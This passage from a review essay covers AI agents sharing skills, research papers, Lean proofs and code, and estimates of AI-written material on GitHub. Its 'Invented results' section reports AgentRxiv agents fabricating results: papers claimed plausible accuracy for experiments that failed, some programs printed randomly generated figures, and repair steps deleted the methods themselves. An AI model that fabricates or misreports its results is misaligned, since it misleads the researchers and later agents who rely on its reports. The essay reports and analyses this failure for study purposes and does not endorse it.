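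Code can transfer especially well. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites records of successful attempts as programs and groups the parts that follow the same pattern. One agent might search two drawers, a desk and a bed for a book, while another searches two shelves and two drawers for a mug. Both go to each place, open it if possible, look for the object and take it when they find it. The system turns each shared pattern into a Python function and discards any function that still fails on other tasks after several repair attempts.

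GPT-4o created one library for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and another for WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. Six models, including GPT-4o, then used these libraries unchanged. Their success rates were:

| Model | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with library | WebArena, alone | WebArena, with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2% | 91.0% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
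| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% | 98.5% | 21.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 94.8% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 99.3% | 23.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8% | 98.5% | 32.5% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0% | 98.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% |

No model did worse with the library. The smaller models gained most on the household tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B with the library did better than GPT-4o without it. The gains were modest on the websites, where pages and goals vary more.

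Huang and colleagues also used ALFWorld, and found that nearly half of all pairings did harm there. Their written skills lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 1.7 points on average, whereas GPT-4o's functions raised it by 44. The experiments used different harnesses, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But small models often have trouble following a long procedure, and a function carries it out for them. Guo and colleagues compared functions with written descriptions of the same procedures, and found success rates of 99.3% with functions and 97.0% with descriptions. This comparison used only GPT-4o, which succeeded 96.3% of the time without skills, so it doesn't measure how much the code helped weaker models.

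Some skills written as text have also transferred between models. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *SKILLGEN* that their system's skills work for models other than the one whose attempts they came from.

### What happens as a library grows

Guo and colleagues also removed the step that combines similar patterns, so the system made skills from each successful attempt separately. The household library grew from 5 skills to 43, and GPT-4o's success rate fell from 99.3% to 53.0%, compared with 96.3% with no library. Many of the 43 skills were slightly different versions of the same procedure, and the agent often chose the wrong one.

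Even good skills may help less when an agent gets many of them at once. In the later version of SkillsBench, curated skills added 19.0 points on tasks that came with two or three of them, but 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Very long skills added 0.7 points. The groups contained different tasks, and only five tasks had very long skills, so the number or length of skills may not be the cause.

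*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents build skill libraries over time. In each of five fields, an agent works through 100 tasks, roughly from easy to hard. After each task, it receives feedback and can add or revise skills. GPT-4o built larger libraries than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. It tended to save a narrow skill for each task, while GPT-5.3-Codex combined related experience into fewer, more general skills.

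Agents did better working through the tasks in sequence than starting each one afresh in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. To see how much of this came from the skills, Guan and colleagues reran some of the sequences without a skill library but left the earlier tasks and feedback in the agent's context. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents that started afresh averaged 0.469, those that kept only their context averaged 0.585, and those that also maintained skills averaged 0.582.

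Writing skills added nothing on average for an agent that could still see everything it had done. The skills tended to help on tasks with one exact answer and hurt on open-ended ones, where agents may have stuck too closely to earlier solutions. But this experiment doesn't test the main purpose of a shared library, which is to help a different agent, or the same one after it has lost its context. Copying the full record of 100 tasks to every new agent would use many tokens, and a few short skills might preserve much of the record's value.

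Controlling which skills each task gets is one way to let a library grow safely. *EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives every task one shared skill and at most one specialised skill, which a model called the router selects. When an agent fails, a stronger model checks whether a skill contained bad advice, left something out, or was the wrong choice for the task. In one example, a single rule about searching rooms helped an agent find an apple but made it lose track of where it had already looked for a cup. Separate skills let the agent complete both tasks.

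Across five benchmarks, this system raised the average scores of five models by 14.9 to 23.8 points compared with no skills, and by 4.0 to 6.8 points compared with the best alternative for each model. A stronger model diagnosed the failures, so these gains don't show what the agents could have achieved by themselves.

### What makes an agent-written skill useful

The first requirement for writing a good skill is some successful experience. Huang and colleagues varied the share of successes among the attempts a skill was based on, and skills based only on failures did worst in all three fields they tested. Failures were still useful when combined with successes. For household tasks, the best skills came from records of mostly failed attempts, which showed what actions the simulation doesn't allow. Agents that almost never succeed at a kind of task are therefore unlikely to write good skills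 for it, even though those are the tasks where they most need help.

Specific advice also matters more than good presentation. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would work better. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When the skills' actual performance differed by at least 5 points, it chose correctly only 15.8% of the time. In one such pair, the better skill warned that some programs don't calculate spreadsheet formulas and said to store the computed values instead. The worse one gave general advice about understanding the requirements before writing code.

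Huang and colleagues then looked for features that the better skills shared, and found three: explaining how a failure happens, giving specific actions, and listing risky actions to avoid. When GPT-5.4 judged the pairs by these criteria, its accuracy rose to 73.8%. This figure is probably too high, because they had derived the criteria from pairs in the same experiment. A more convincing result is that adding the criteria to the skill-writing instructions improved the skills in all nine combinations they tried, by 1.55 points on average. Instructions to be clear, complete and well organised made the skills slightly worse.

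Even a capable model can't reliably recognise a good skill by reading it, so the skill has to be tested. A useful test includes tasks that the agent can already do. Suppose a skill lets an agent solve 9 of 50 tasks that it previously failed, but makes it fail 5 that it previously solved. A developer who tested only the earlier failures would see the 9 gains and miss the 5 losses. The system that Ma and colleagues built counts both gains and losses, uses them to revise the skill, and keeps it only if the net effect is positive. On tasks not used in this process, the system raised the average accuracy of each of the eight models tested by 3.3 to 10.1 points.

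Trials like this need a reliable way to score the results, which is why most of the successes involve code, calculations or simulated environments. Tao and colleagues limit Skill∞ to work that software can score automatically, and Guo and colleagues say their method doesn't help with writing or understanding text. Testing can also take a lot of computation. Tao and colleagues used millions of tokens on each skill, which makes sense for a monthly report that hundreds of agents will prepare but not for a one-off job.

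## How agents build on each other's findings and experience

An agent can run `fixdates` without understanding it, but a research finding is useful only once an agent has read it, judged it and acted on it. Suppose one of the rainfall agents reports that gauges near the coast read too low in strong wind. An agent forecasting floods has to decide whether the report is right, whether it applies to its own stations, and what to change. A mistaken report can be harder to notice than a faulty script, because the script may crash while the report can look just like a sound one. Unlike most tools, findings can also show later agents which approaches have already failed.

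### AgentRxiv

Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built *AgentRxiv*, a preprint server for agents modelled on arXiv and other sites where scientists post papers before peer review. When an agent uploads a paper, the server extracts the text and lets other agents read it immediately. For each search, it compares the query's embedding with those of the stored papers and returns the closest matches.

The papers came from Agent Laboratory, an earlier system in which agents with roles such as PhD student, engineer and professor review the literature, run experiments and write a report. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and had to find prompting techniques that would help a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. For each new paper, they read five earlier papers from AgentRxiv and five from arXiv.

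GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems without any special technique. Over a run of 40 papers, the best accuracy rose to 78.2%. The agents often combined earlier techniques or wrote improved versions of them, such as "Meta-Mirror Prompting 2". The most successful technique, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, has the model reason about a problem along several paths and uses its confidence in each to choose an answer. Three repeat runs reached 77.4% on average.

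Schmidgall and Moor also ran the system without access to AgentRxiv, so the agents could read only arXiv. Accuracy levelled off at 73.4% to 73.8% after about ten papers. The four runs with access averaged 77.6%, about 4 points higher.

They then ran three laboratories at once, which could read each other's papers as soon as they appeared:

| | One laboratory | Three laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 40 | 120 |
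| Best accuracy | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Papers written before reaching 76.2% | 23 | 7 |
| Running time | 50.6 hours | 42.4 to 64.0 hours each |
| Cost | $92.0 | $279.6 |

The three laboratories made faster progress at first but cost three times as much. If the figure of seven papers is per laboratory, the three had written about 21 by then, so they saved time but hardly any work. They sometimes tested the same idea without knowing it. Their best accuracy averaged 78.7%, only five or six problems out of 500 better than the four single runs.

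### How much of the rise could be luck

The agents tried many techniques on the same 500 problems, and the headline figure is the best score. Even if none of the techniques worked, the best of many scores would probably be above 70.2%. If each score varied independently around 70.2%, the standard deviation would be √(0.702 × 0.298 / 500), or about 2 points. The best of 40 such scores would typically be about 2.2 standard deviations above that average, or roughly 74.6%.

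Luck could therefore explain up to about half of the 8-point rise. The true share is probably smaller, because all the techniques were tested on the same problems and their scores would vary less than this calculation assumes. The result for the runs without AgentRxiv is also a best score, so it benefited from the same kind of luck, and it was still about 4 points lower.

A weakness of that comparison is that agents with access to earlier papers could see which techniques had scored well on these problems, so they had more opportunity to fit their own techniques to the benchmark. Tests on other problems are better evidence. With Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 74.9% to 81.6% on medical exam questions, from 63.1% to 70.8% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 36.4% to 38.9% on graduate-level science questions.

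The technique was less useful for other models. Across five models, including GPT-4o mini, average accuracy on MATH-500 rose by only 1 point, so the other four gained little if anything there. On the graduate-level science questions, the average fell slightly. Schmidgall and Moor compared the technique with methods that answer each problem once, so some of its advantage may come from working through each problem several times, which earlier researchers had found helpful.

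### Invented results

Many of the papers were unreliable. When an experiment crashed, the software that repaired the code sometimes removed the error by deleting the core of the method or replacing it with a placeholder. Some programs printed realistic accuracy figures that they had generated at random. Other experiments never worked, but the agents still wrote papers with plausible results. A large share of the experiments failed completely, with accuracy near 0%.

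Schmidgall and Moor suspect that their own system encouraged this. It scored draft papers by the criteria of a leading AI conference and kept the best draft, and drafts that reported higher accuracy probably scored better. People checked the code and output behind every accuracy figure that Schmidgall and Moor reported. But papers became available as soon as agents uploaded them, so later agents could have built on results that nobody had checked.

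Schmidgall and Moor judged the techniques to be mostly variations on existing methods, despite their original-sounding names. Plagiarism detectors, however, found no copying in the abstracts of the best papers.

### Papers designed for agents

Later projects have changed what agents publish. *AgentRxiv* kept the form of a scientific paper, which usually leaves out failed attempts and many of the details needed to repeat the work. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the paper with a package of files that contains the reasoning, working code, raw evidence and a history of the research, including dead ends. With such a package, agents answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, up from 72.4%. Their success rate in reproducing results rose less, from 57.4% to 64.4%. On tasks that extended earlier research, records of failures helped agents avoid repeating them.

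*Clarus* (2026) proposes a wider network in which agents share projects, computers and credit for results. Its only test was a case study in generating papers, which provides little evidence on whether such a network would speed up research.

### Sharing records of successful actions

Agents can also share their experience directly, without writing it up. Kim, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* on ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebArena (website tasks), the two environments that Guo and colleagues used to test skill libraries. Between 35 and 37 models contributed records of successful actions in each environment, and 34 models used them.

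The system splits each record into short pieces that agents can search by situation. For every step, it creates an embedding of the task, the previous five steps and what the agent can see, and stores it with the five steps that came next. For example, an agent that has to clean an apple and is standing in front of a closed fridge can search for what other agents did in a similar position, even if they were looking for a potato. At each step, a language model decides whether a search is worthwhile.

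Kim and colleagues measured directly how useful each stored piece was, since advice from similar situations doesn't always help. An agent first attempted a training task without any records. The researchers then returned to a random point in that attempt, gave the agent one stored piece, and let it continue. The piece's value was the new result minus the original one, so it was positive if the agent went from failure to success and negative if the reverse happened. A single measurement is unreliable because the result may change by chance on a second try. But 3,550 measurements on ALFWorld and 290 on WebArena were enough to train simple models that rank pieces by how much they are likely to help.

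The results on new tasks, averaged over five runs, were:

| | ALFWorld, success | ALFWorld, steps | WebArena, success | WebArena, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 47.1% | 11.8 | 18.2% | 22.0 |
| Most similar piece | 55.1% | 11.2 | 20.5% | 20.3 |
| Piece chosen by the best ranking model | 64.3% | 10.3 | 20.5% | 19.9 |

The ALFWorld gain is large, but the WebArena gain is only two more tasks out of 88 and could easily be luck. Kim and colleagues tried three ranking models, and the table gives the best one for each environment, which makes ranking look somewhat better than it would be in practice. On ALFWorld, the other two models still reached 57.2% and 58.6%.

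Retrieved records made prompts longer, but the agents wasted less effort, and tokens per solved task fell by 11% to 34% in separate tests of two models. Records from other types of household task also helped. With only those records, agents had a success rate of 59.9% on ALFWorld, well above the rate without records.

Records from weaker models helped about as much as those from stronger ones. By contrast, in the spreadsheet experiment by Huang and colleagues, a skill based on a weak model's attempts made GPT-5.4 perform worse. One likely reason for the difference is that Kim and colleagues stored only successful attempts. If a weak model manages to clean an apple, its record contains steps that work, whereas a skill contains a model's interpretation of its experience, which may be wrong.

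The experiment also gives some support to the premise that a larger memory is more useful. As Kim and colleagues expanded the ALFWorld memory from a tenth of its full size to the whole, success rose at every stage. On WebArena, success dipped at half size before recovering. But the ALFWorld memory was mostly the work of three contributors, which supplied 98.6% of it. The biggest contributor was a small model trained specifically for ALFWorld. The other contributors' records were unusually useful, making up 1.4% of the memory but 31.8% of what agents retrieved. Some new tasks also took place in rooms or on websites like those in the stored records, an advantage that an agent starting a different kind of job wouldn't have.

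### Shared research projects

*Agora* (Zhang, Zou et al., 2026) describes a project that researchers at NVIDIA ran in April and May 2026 with 13 agents, no central planner and no assigned tasks. The agents shared their work through Git, software that tracks changes to code. Each contribution was a result, idea, check or proposal, and it linked to the earlier work it built on. The agents had to set the weights of a small language model without training it, using 141 existing models of different designs. The measure was how well the model predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

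Over almost 12 days, the agents made 1,703 contributions and lowered the score from 3.39 to 1.899. A conventionally trained model of similar size scores about 1.0. In the first attempt, an agent copied pieces of other models' weights, which made the score worse, at 4.68. The agent published this failure with an explanation, and half an hour later it reached 2.52 by using another model's predictions instead of its weights. Within six hours, three agents had extended the idea to reach 1.93.

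The evidence that agents reused each other's work is unusually clear. The best result descended from 144 earlier contributions, and 115 of the 144 links between them connected different accounts. Another agent followed up on 194 of the 232 record-setting results within six hours. Agents also posted 165 checks of each other's work and reported no failures, but any failed checks they didn't post would be missing from this count.

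But heavy reuse did not lead to steady progress. The first 18 scored attempts produced about 98% of the improvement, and the other 1,106 produced the rest. Most agents were refining the same approach. When progress stalled, Zhang and colleagues added displays of neglected ideas and told eight agents to consult them. Within hours, one agent made an improvement using a part of the model that others had been unable to exploit. The gains that followed were tiny, and the last was far smaller than the difference between running the same code on two types of chip.

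A shared record may have helped the agents get through the easy improvements quickly, but there was no comparison run in which agents worked alone. Zhang and colleagues say that measuring the record's effect on discovery would require such a run.

### AI results that build on earlier AI results

EinsteinArena, which opened in March 2026, lets agents from outside its team work on open mathematical problems. Each problem has a public leaderboard, a discussion board and a program that scores solutions. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May agents had set new records on 11 of EinsteinArena's 15 problems.

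In several cases, agents started from an earlier AI system's result. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, and TTT-Discover, which trains a model further while it works on a problem, had both found good solutions to a problem about how functions overlap with themselves. Their solutions approximated a function with 50,000 steps. One agent improved on them by using 100,000 steps, four others refined its version, and one of those four then used 400,000. Together, the five agents raised the record from AlphaEvolve's 0.9610 to 0.9626.

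Another problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in 11, where AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593. Several agents tried to fit 594 and got stuck on an arrangement with small overlaps. Then an agent named alpha_omega_agents posted a different arrangement with much less overlap. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, started from that arrangement and switched to a scoring formula that was easier to optimise, which almost eliminated the overlaps. It noticed that the remaining numbers were close to whole numbers, and rounding them gave an exact solution. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the method to 604 spheres.

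In these documented cases, AI results fed into later AI results, and software can confirm the gains. The cases don't show how much sharing contributed, because no group of agents worked on the same problems without sharing. Checking the results also took work. Bianchi and colleagues repeatedly had to fix the scoring programs to keep out invalid solutions, and the program for the sphere problem needed 80-digit arithmetic.

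### Proofs that later agents can reuse

Proof checkers make it much easier to rely on somebody else's finding. A formal proof is one that a computer has normally checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Once a proof checker such as Lean has accepted a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove larger ones, the lemma is almost a tool, because a later agent can call it by name without reading its proof.

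People and agents can therefore divide up a proof without having to trust each other. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how mathematicians can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and combine them, confident that each is correct. *Prove2Me* (2026) applies this to agents, which split hard theorems into smaller problems and add their results to a permanent shared library.

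Lean does not check whether a theorem means what its author intended. For example, any statement about all even primes greater than 2 is true, because no such numbers exist. An agent could prove such a statement and add nothing to mathematics. The definitions a theorem uses can have similar faults.

This matters more as AI systems prove more theorems. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. The post recommends running several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and says nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's papers.

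### mathlib and Tau Ceti

Most Lean projects build on mathlib, a large library maintained by volunteers. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* allows AI-written code, but contributors must say which AI tools they used and how, and must understand and vouch for everything they submit. Each change must pass automated tests and get a human maintainer's approval. The guide warns that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell far short of mathlib's standards, mainly because a lemma has to be general and fit well with the rest of the library. A correct proof that doesn't meet these standards can take up more of maintainers' time than it saves.

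Maintainers were already busy, with just under 2,000 proposed changes open in September 2025. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman describes a proposal to send AI contributions instead to a separate library, called "merely true" to reflect its lower bar for entry.

Tau Ceti is a library in which AI systems write and review all the mathematics, while people decide what it should cover and write the review criteria. The reviewers look for empty statements, faulty definitions and code that would be hard to reuse. Tau Ceti builds on mathlib and doesn't submit material to it, but mathlib's contributors can adapt what they find useful. Tau Ceti's organisers say that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, but they expect trust to grow as later work uses them successfully.

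Other projects have begun to build on Tau Ceti. The *TauCeti* entry in Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists nine packages that depend on the library. One is Tau Ceti's own plan of work, and two belong to a single algebra project. Another, EpsilonEridani, is a library written and reviewed by AI, which makes it a documented case of AI-written mathematics building on an earlier AI-written library. The listing doesn't show how many of Tau Ceti's lemmas these packages use or how much work they save.

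Agents can also make old proofs easier to reuse. In AINTLIB, a number-theory library maintained by four Claude accounts, agents break long proofs into parts and generalise results, much as a tool-making agent replaces fixed values with parameters. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation with AI but worry about doing it too quickly. They write that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

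### Screening findings that software can't check

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, so people have to screen new findings, and agents can write papers much faster than people can check them. *Prove2Me* acknowledges that open submission invites low-quality and malicious material even on a platform for formal proofs, and suggests a reputation system for contributors as one possible safeguard.

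A preprint server could also limit how many papers each person posts. If the limit were two a month, for example, one submitter would need 20 months to post as many papers as Schmidgall and Moor's single laboratory wrote in 51 hours. Such a limit would save moderators' time, but it would delay good papers from anyone who had more than two and still admit bad papers from anyone who stayed within it. A server that could identify weak papers with little effort would do better to reject them and let productive researchers post as much as they liked.

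## How much AI-written material is in public repositories

AI systems write all of Tau Ceti's mathematics, so its origin is clear. Most public repositories mix work by people and agents, and contributors rarely have to say which is which. Estimates of how much AI has written therefore depend on the traces that agents happen to leave.

Most estimates count commits or pull requests. A commit is a saved set of changes to a repository, stored with its author's name and a short message. A pull request proposes adding one or more commits to a project, which lets someone review them before they are merged. Both are crude units, since a commit that corrects a comma counts as much as one that adds 10,000 lines.

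### How to recognise an agent's work

| Trace | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | OpenHands, an open-source agent, commits under its own account | Agents that commit under the name of the developer who runs them |
| Commit message | A closing line, or trailer, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | Commits by agents that add no such line, or whose users have switched it off |
| Author name | Aider, another open-source agent, adds "(aider)" to the developer's name | Nearly all other agents |
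| Configuration file | `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which give agents instructions about a project | Which commits an agent wrote, if any |
| Pull request | OpenAI's Codex opens pull requests that researchers can recognise | Work that agents commit directly |

Many of these traces depend on settings. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that users of Anthropic's Claude Code can replace its trailer with any text, and users of the code editor Cursor can turn its trailer off. Another editor, Visual Studio Code, changed its default for crediting GitHub's Copilot in three consecutive releases. A count of these traces can therefore rise or fall because a company changed a setting, even if agents do the same amount of work.

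Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, measured how many AI commits different detection methods miss. They searched World of Code, an archive that covers more than 180 million repositories. In the October 2025 version, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code by checking both bot accounts and commit messages, but only 28,154 of these (3.3%) could be found from bot accounts alone.

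The true share is probably lower still, because the combined total leaves out commits that left no trace. But when Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, only 75% of the commit-message matches were correct, compared with all of the bot-account matches. If that error rate applied to Claude Code, bot accounts would still have revealed less than 5% of its commits.

Counting pull requests instead gives almost the opposite picture of which agents are active. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commits with AIDev, a collection of pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025:

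| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in World of Code |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The periods differ too little to explain gaps this large. Codex and Cursor often work through pull requests that a project squashes, combining all the commits into one and losing the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly. Counting pull requests rather than commits also changes what agents seem to do. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but 21% of its classified commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

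### How far to trust the census totals

Khosravani and Mockus also report that agents made over 320,000 commits a month at their peak, but they date the peak inconsistently. The abstract and main text put it between December 2025 and March 2026, in the period covered by the April 2026 version of the archive, while a figure caption puts it in mid-2025. The later date fits their other numbers better, though not perfectly. They list 1.77 million commits for the five months to April 2026, an average of about 355,000 a month. This is above the stated peak even though the total excludes Copilot's agent, the most active one in the previous version of the archive.

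A bigger problem is that the archive misses many commits. According to AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026), Claude Code made 2.6 million public commits on GitHub in one week of March 2026. The census lists about a third as many for Claude Code over five months. Part of the gap may be because World of Code collects recent commits incompletely and tries to count copied repositories only once. The census is therefore good evidence of how much one method misses compared with another, but not of the total amount of AI-written code.

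### Detecting agents without their markers

If agents wrote in a recognisable style, researchers could identify their commits without markers. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects by hiding the markers and training detectors on what remained. Given one commit by an agent and one by a person, the best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be AI-written 86% of the time. It relied mostly on the length of the message and the size of the change. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, and the typical human one had 10.

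That isn't accurate enough when most commits come from people. About 6% of recent commits in these projects carried an agent's marker, and only a third of the commits that the best detector flagged had one. If agents wrote 59 of 1,000 commits, a detector might catch 35 of them but wrongly flag 71 of the 941 human commits, about twice as many. Some of the commits that seem wrongly flagged may be agents' commits without a marker, so the detectors could be more accurate than these figures suggest.

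Even someone who reads the code may not be able to tell whether AI wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a case in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a 95-file pull request because it looked AI-generated. The commits had no marker of AI use, and the contributor said AI had helped only with autocompletion.

### AI's share of activity on GitHub

EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports figures from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. More than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 started as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests, about six times the March number. Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub counts only agents it can detect, so the real share is probably higher. The figure measures pull requests rather than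 lines of code, and people may have rewritten much of a draft before merging it.

The same figures imply that pull requests without a detected agent rose from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. Either people also became much more active, or many agents went undetected.

GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, which seem to account for most of the activity. AI Focus counted 57.8 million public commits in a week of March 2026, a rate of about 3 billion a year. GitHub reported 34.3 billion commits, public and private, in the year to September. If the counts are comparable, less than a tenth of commits were public. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence about code that outsiders can reuse.

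Estimates of the share of public pull requests with coding agents' markers vary widely. *Agent Trends*, by Amplifying, a company that tracks coding agents, reports 32.5% for a sample up to 27 September. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports 30.1% for October across 32 programming languages, but only 17.8% in a sample of 1,990 pull requests from late November. The November sample came from two periods, so it may not be representative.

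Some of the tracker's signals also seem to have stopped working. Google's agent Jules went from 27,021 marked pull requests in one week of October to 9 in one week of November, and Copilot's agent went from 12,966 to 170. A change in how the agents mark their work, or in how Amplifying searches for it, is more likely than nearly all their users stopping within a month. These agents made too few pull requests to explain the fall in the overall share, but their figures show that trends based on markers can be misleading.

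Another way to measure adoption is to count projects with any trace of an agent. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. A single configuration file is enough for a project to count, so the estimate shows how many projects have tried agents rather than how much the agents wrote.

### Code that other software depends on

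An abandoned homework project and a library that millions of programs use each count as one repository, but only the library matters much to later work. Developers publish libraries as packages that others can download and build on. Markers also appear in this code, though very unevenly.

In 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most-used packages, the share of commits that declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Nearly all of the increase came from people crediting an AI assistant, mostly Claude Code. The share of commits that named an agent as the author was about 0.4% at the start and end of this period and peaked at 1.33% in between.

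Of the 3,533 repositories with any commits that year, 687 had at least one marked commit, so the median active repository had none. The top ten repositories supplied 40.8% of the marked commits, and the top hundred supplied 84.9%. One company's practices can dominate these counts. Packages for Microsoft's .NET platform had the highest share of any large group, at 6.84%, but only 0.88% without repositories belonging to Microsoft and its projects.

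The measured share of commits with AI markers depends more on the choice of projects than on the choice of markers. In the first half of 2026, 4.13% of commits to the most-used packages had a marker, compared with 1.05% in fifteen large projects, many of them written in C. Searching for more kinds of marker raised either figure by only about half a percentage point.

| Activity | Period | Share with a detected AI marker |
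|---|---|---|
| All pull requests on GitHub, public and private | September 2026 | Over 40% |
| Public pull requests in 32 languages | October 2026 | 30.1% |
| All public commits on GitHub | Mid-March 2026 | About 5% |
| Commits to 1,226 established projects | June 2025 to August 2026 | About 6% |
| Commits to repositories behind the most-used packages | July 2026 | 5.32% |

In March, the marked share of commits was about 5% in both widely used packages and other public code. The packages' share hardly changed through July, while agents' share of pull requests on GitHub more than doubled between March and September. Maintainers of important packages may have been slower to accept agents' work, or less willing to label it, but commits and pull requests are too different for this comparison to establish whether they were. These figures therefore don't show that widely used code contains less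 AI-written material than other public code.

### Published skills

Skills are easier to count because each one has a SKILL.md file, but it is just as hard to tell who wrote them. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 138,133 of these files, not counting exact copies, from 20,556 public repositories. At least 14.4% had an explicit sign that AI generated them. The true share written by AI is probably higher, because many AI-written files have no such sign. One repository supplied about an eighth of the collection.

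Zhang and colleagues ran 31 automatic checks on each file, based on the official format and on common advice about safe and portable software. They found at least one defect in 91.8% of the skills. This figure overstates the problem because the checks include trivial faults. For example, 44.3% of the skills repeated their own name as a heading, which wastes a few words but does little harm.

A more serious fault, which Zhang and colleagues found in 52.3% of cases, is a description that doesn't say when to use the skill. Such a description can hide a useful skill, much as "helper functions" would hide `fixdates`. To measure the effect, they searched the descriptions of 20,000 skills. The right skill came first 88.5% of the time if its description was sound and 82.6% if it was faulty. With less informative searches, the figures were 26.7% and 24.3%. Faulty descriptions therefore made skills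 only slightly harder to find. The search only matched words, so an agent that lets a language model choose might get different results.

Other skills are easy to find but hard to use elsewhere. Some contain a path to a folder on the author's computer, require one particular model, or use commands that work on only one operating system. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people often solve a problem in conversation with an agent and then save the conversation as a skill. This would explain why so many skills contain details from a single job, but the researchers did not test the explanation.

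Skills marked as AI-generated had more defects, averaging 3.23 compared with 2.34 for the rest. They were also more likely to have a safety problem, such as a stored password or a command that deletes files without asking (18.9% compared with 8.2%). The unmarked group probably contains many AI-written skills, so this isn't a fair comparison of AI and human authors. People who leave a marker in place may also be less careful in other ways.

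Three simple rules, about descriptions, headings and long blocks of code, would catch 71.9% of these defects. When Zhang and colleagues gave a small model, GPT-4o mini, a list of each skill's defects, it fixed 58.4% of them and rarely introduced new ones. It did not remove any of the instructions that bypassed safety checks, though the sample contained few of these.

### Duplicates and dead links

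The number of published skills also overstates how many different things agents can learn from them. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, studied 40,285 skills listed on the marketplace skills.sh on 5 February 2026 and found that 46.3% shared a name with at least one other, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The marketplace had listed only 2,179 skills twenty days earlier, and 8,857 were added in a single day.

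Shared names are an imperfect sign of duplication, because two skills called "code review" might give quite different advice and nearly identical skills might have different names. Ling and colleagues also compared the meanings of names and descriptions, but many descriptions were too short or formulaic to distinguish duplicates from loosely related skills this way.

Raw search counts can greatly overstate the number of distinct, relevant skills. For *Inside the Skill Market*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026) searched four marketplaces for software-engineering skills and got 775,790 results. After they removed repeats, many of which probably came from overlapping search terms, 25,139 skills remained. They judged 13,564 of these relevant, and 2,067 of those, or 15%, belonged to repositories that no longer existed.

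### Why these counts don't measure reuse

A commit shows that somebody produced and stored a change. A merged pull request also shows that somebody, or some automatic process, accepted it. Neither shows whether a later AI system found and used the code. High counts can result from a lack of reuse. If ten agents each write their own version of `fixdates`, they leave ten commits, but if nine of them use the first one's script, there may be only one. Skills with matching names may likewise exist because their authors didn't look for an earlier version or didn't like what they found.

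Installation counts come closer to measuring use. In Ling and colleagues' data, web-search skills made up 1.4% of listings but averaged 1,268 installations each, while the largest category, infrastructure, made up 24.0% of listings and averaged 114. The number of skills published in a category is therefore a poor guide to demand. But an agent may never open an installed skill, and most of these skills carry no reliable sign of whether AI wrote them.

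A later agent is likely to read a project's agent configuration files, which can't be assumed of an ordinary script. Robbes and colleagues explain that agents sometimes write these files to record how a project works, and that the harness then adds them to the context of later sessions. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude configuration files in 21,078 projects, and 63.6% of these projects also had commits with Claude's marker. In many of the projects with both, Claude probably worked with the project's instructions in its context. The count doesn't separate files written by agents from files written by people, or measure whether the instructions improved the work.

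To find out whether agents reuse what others have made, researchers have to look at which files the agents open during a task, which functions they call, and what they rewrite from scratch.

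## Whether coding agents reuse existing code or write it again

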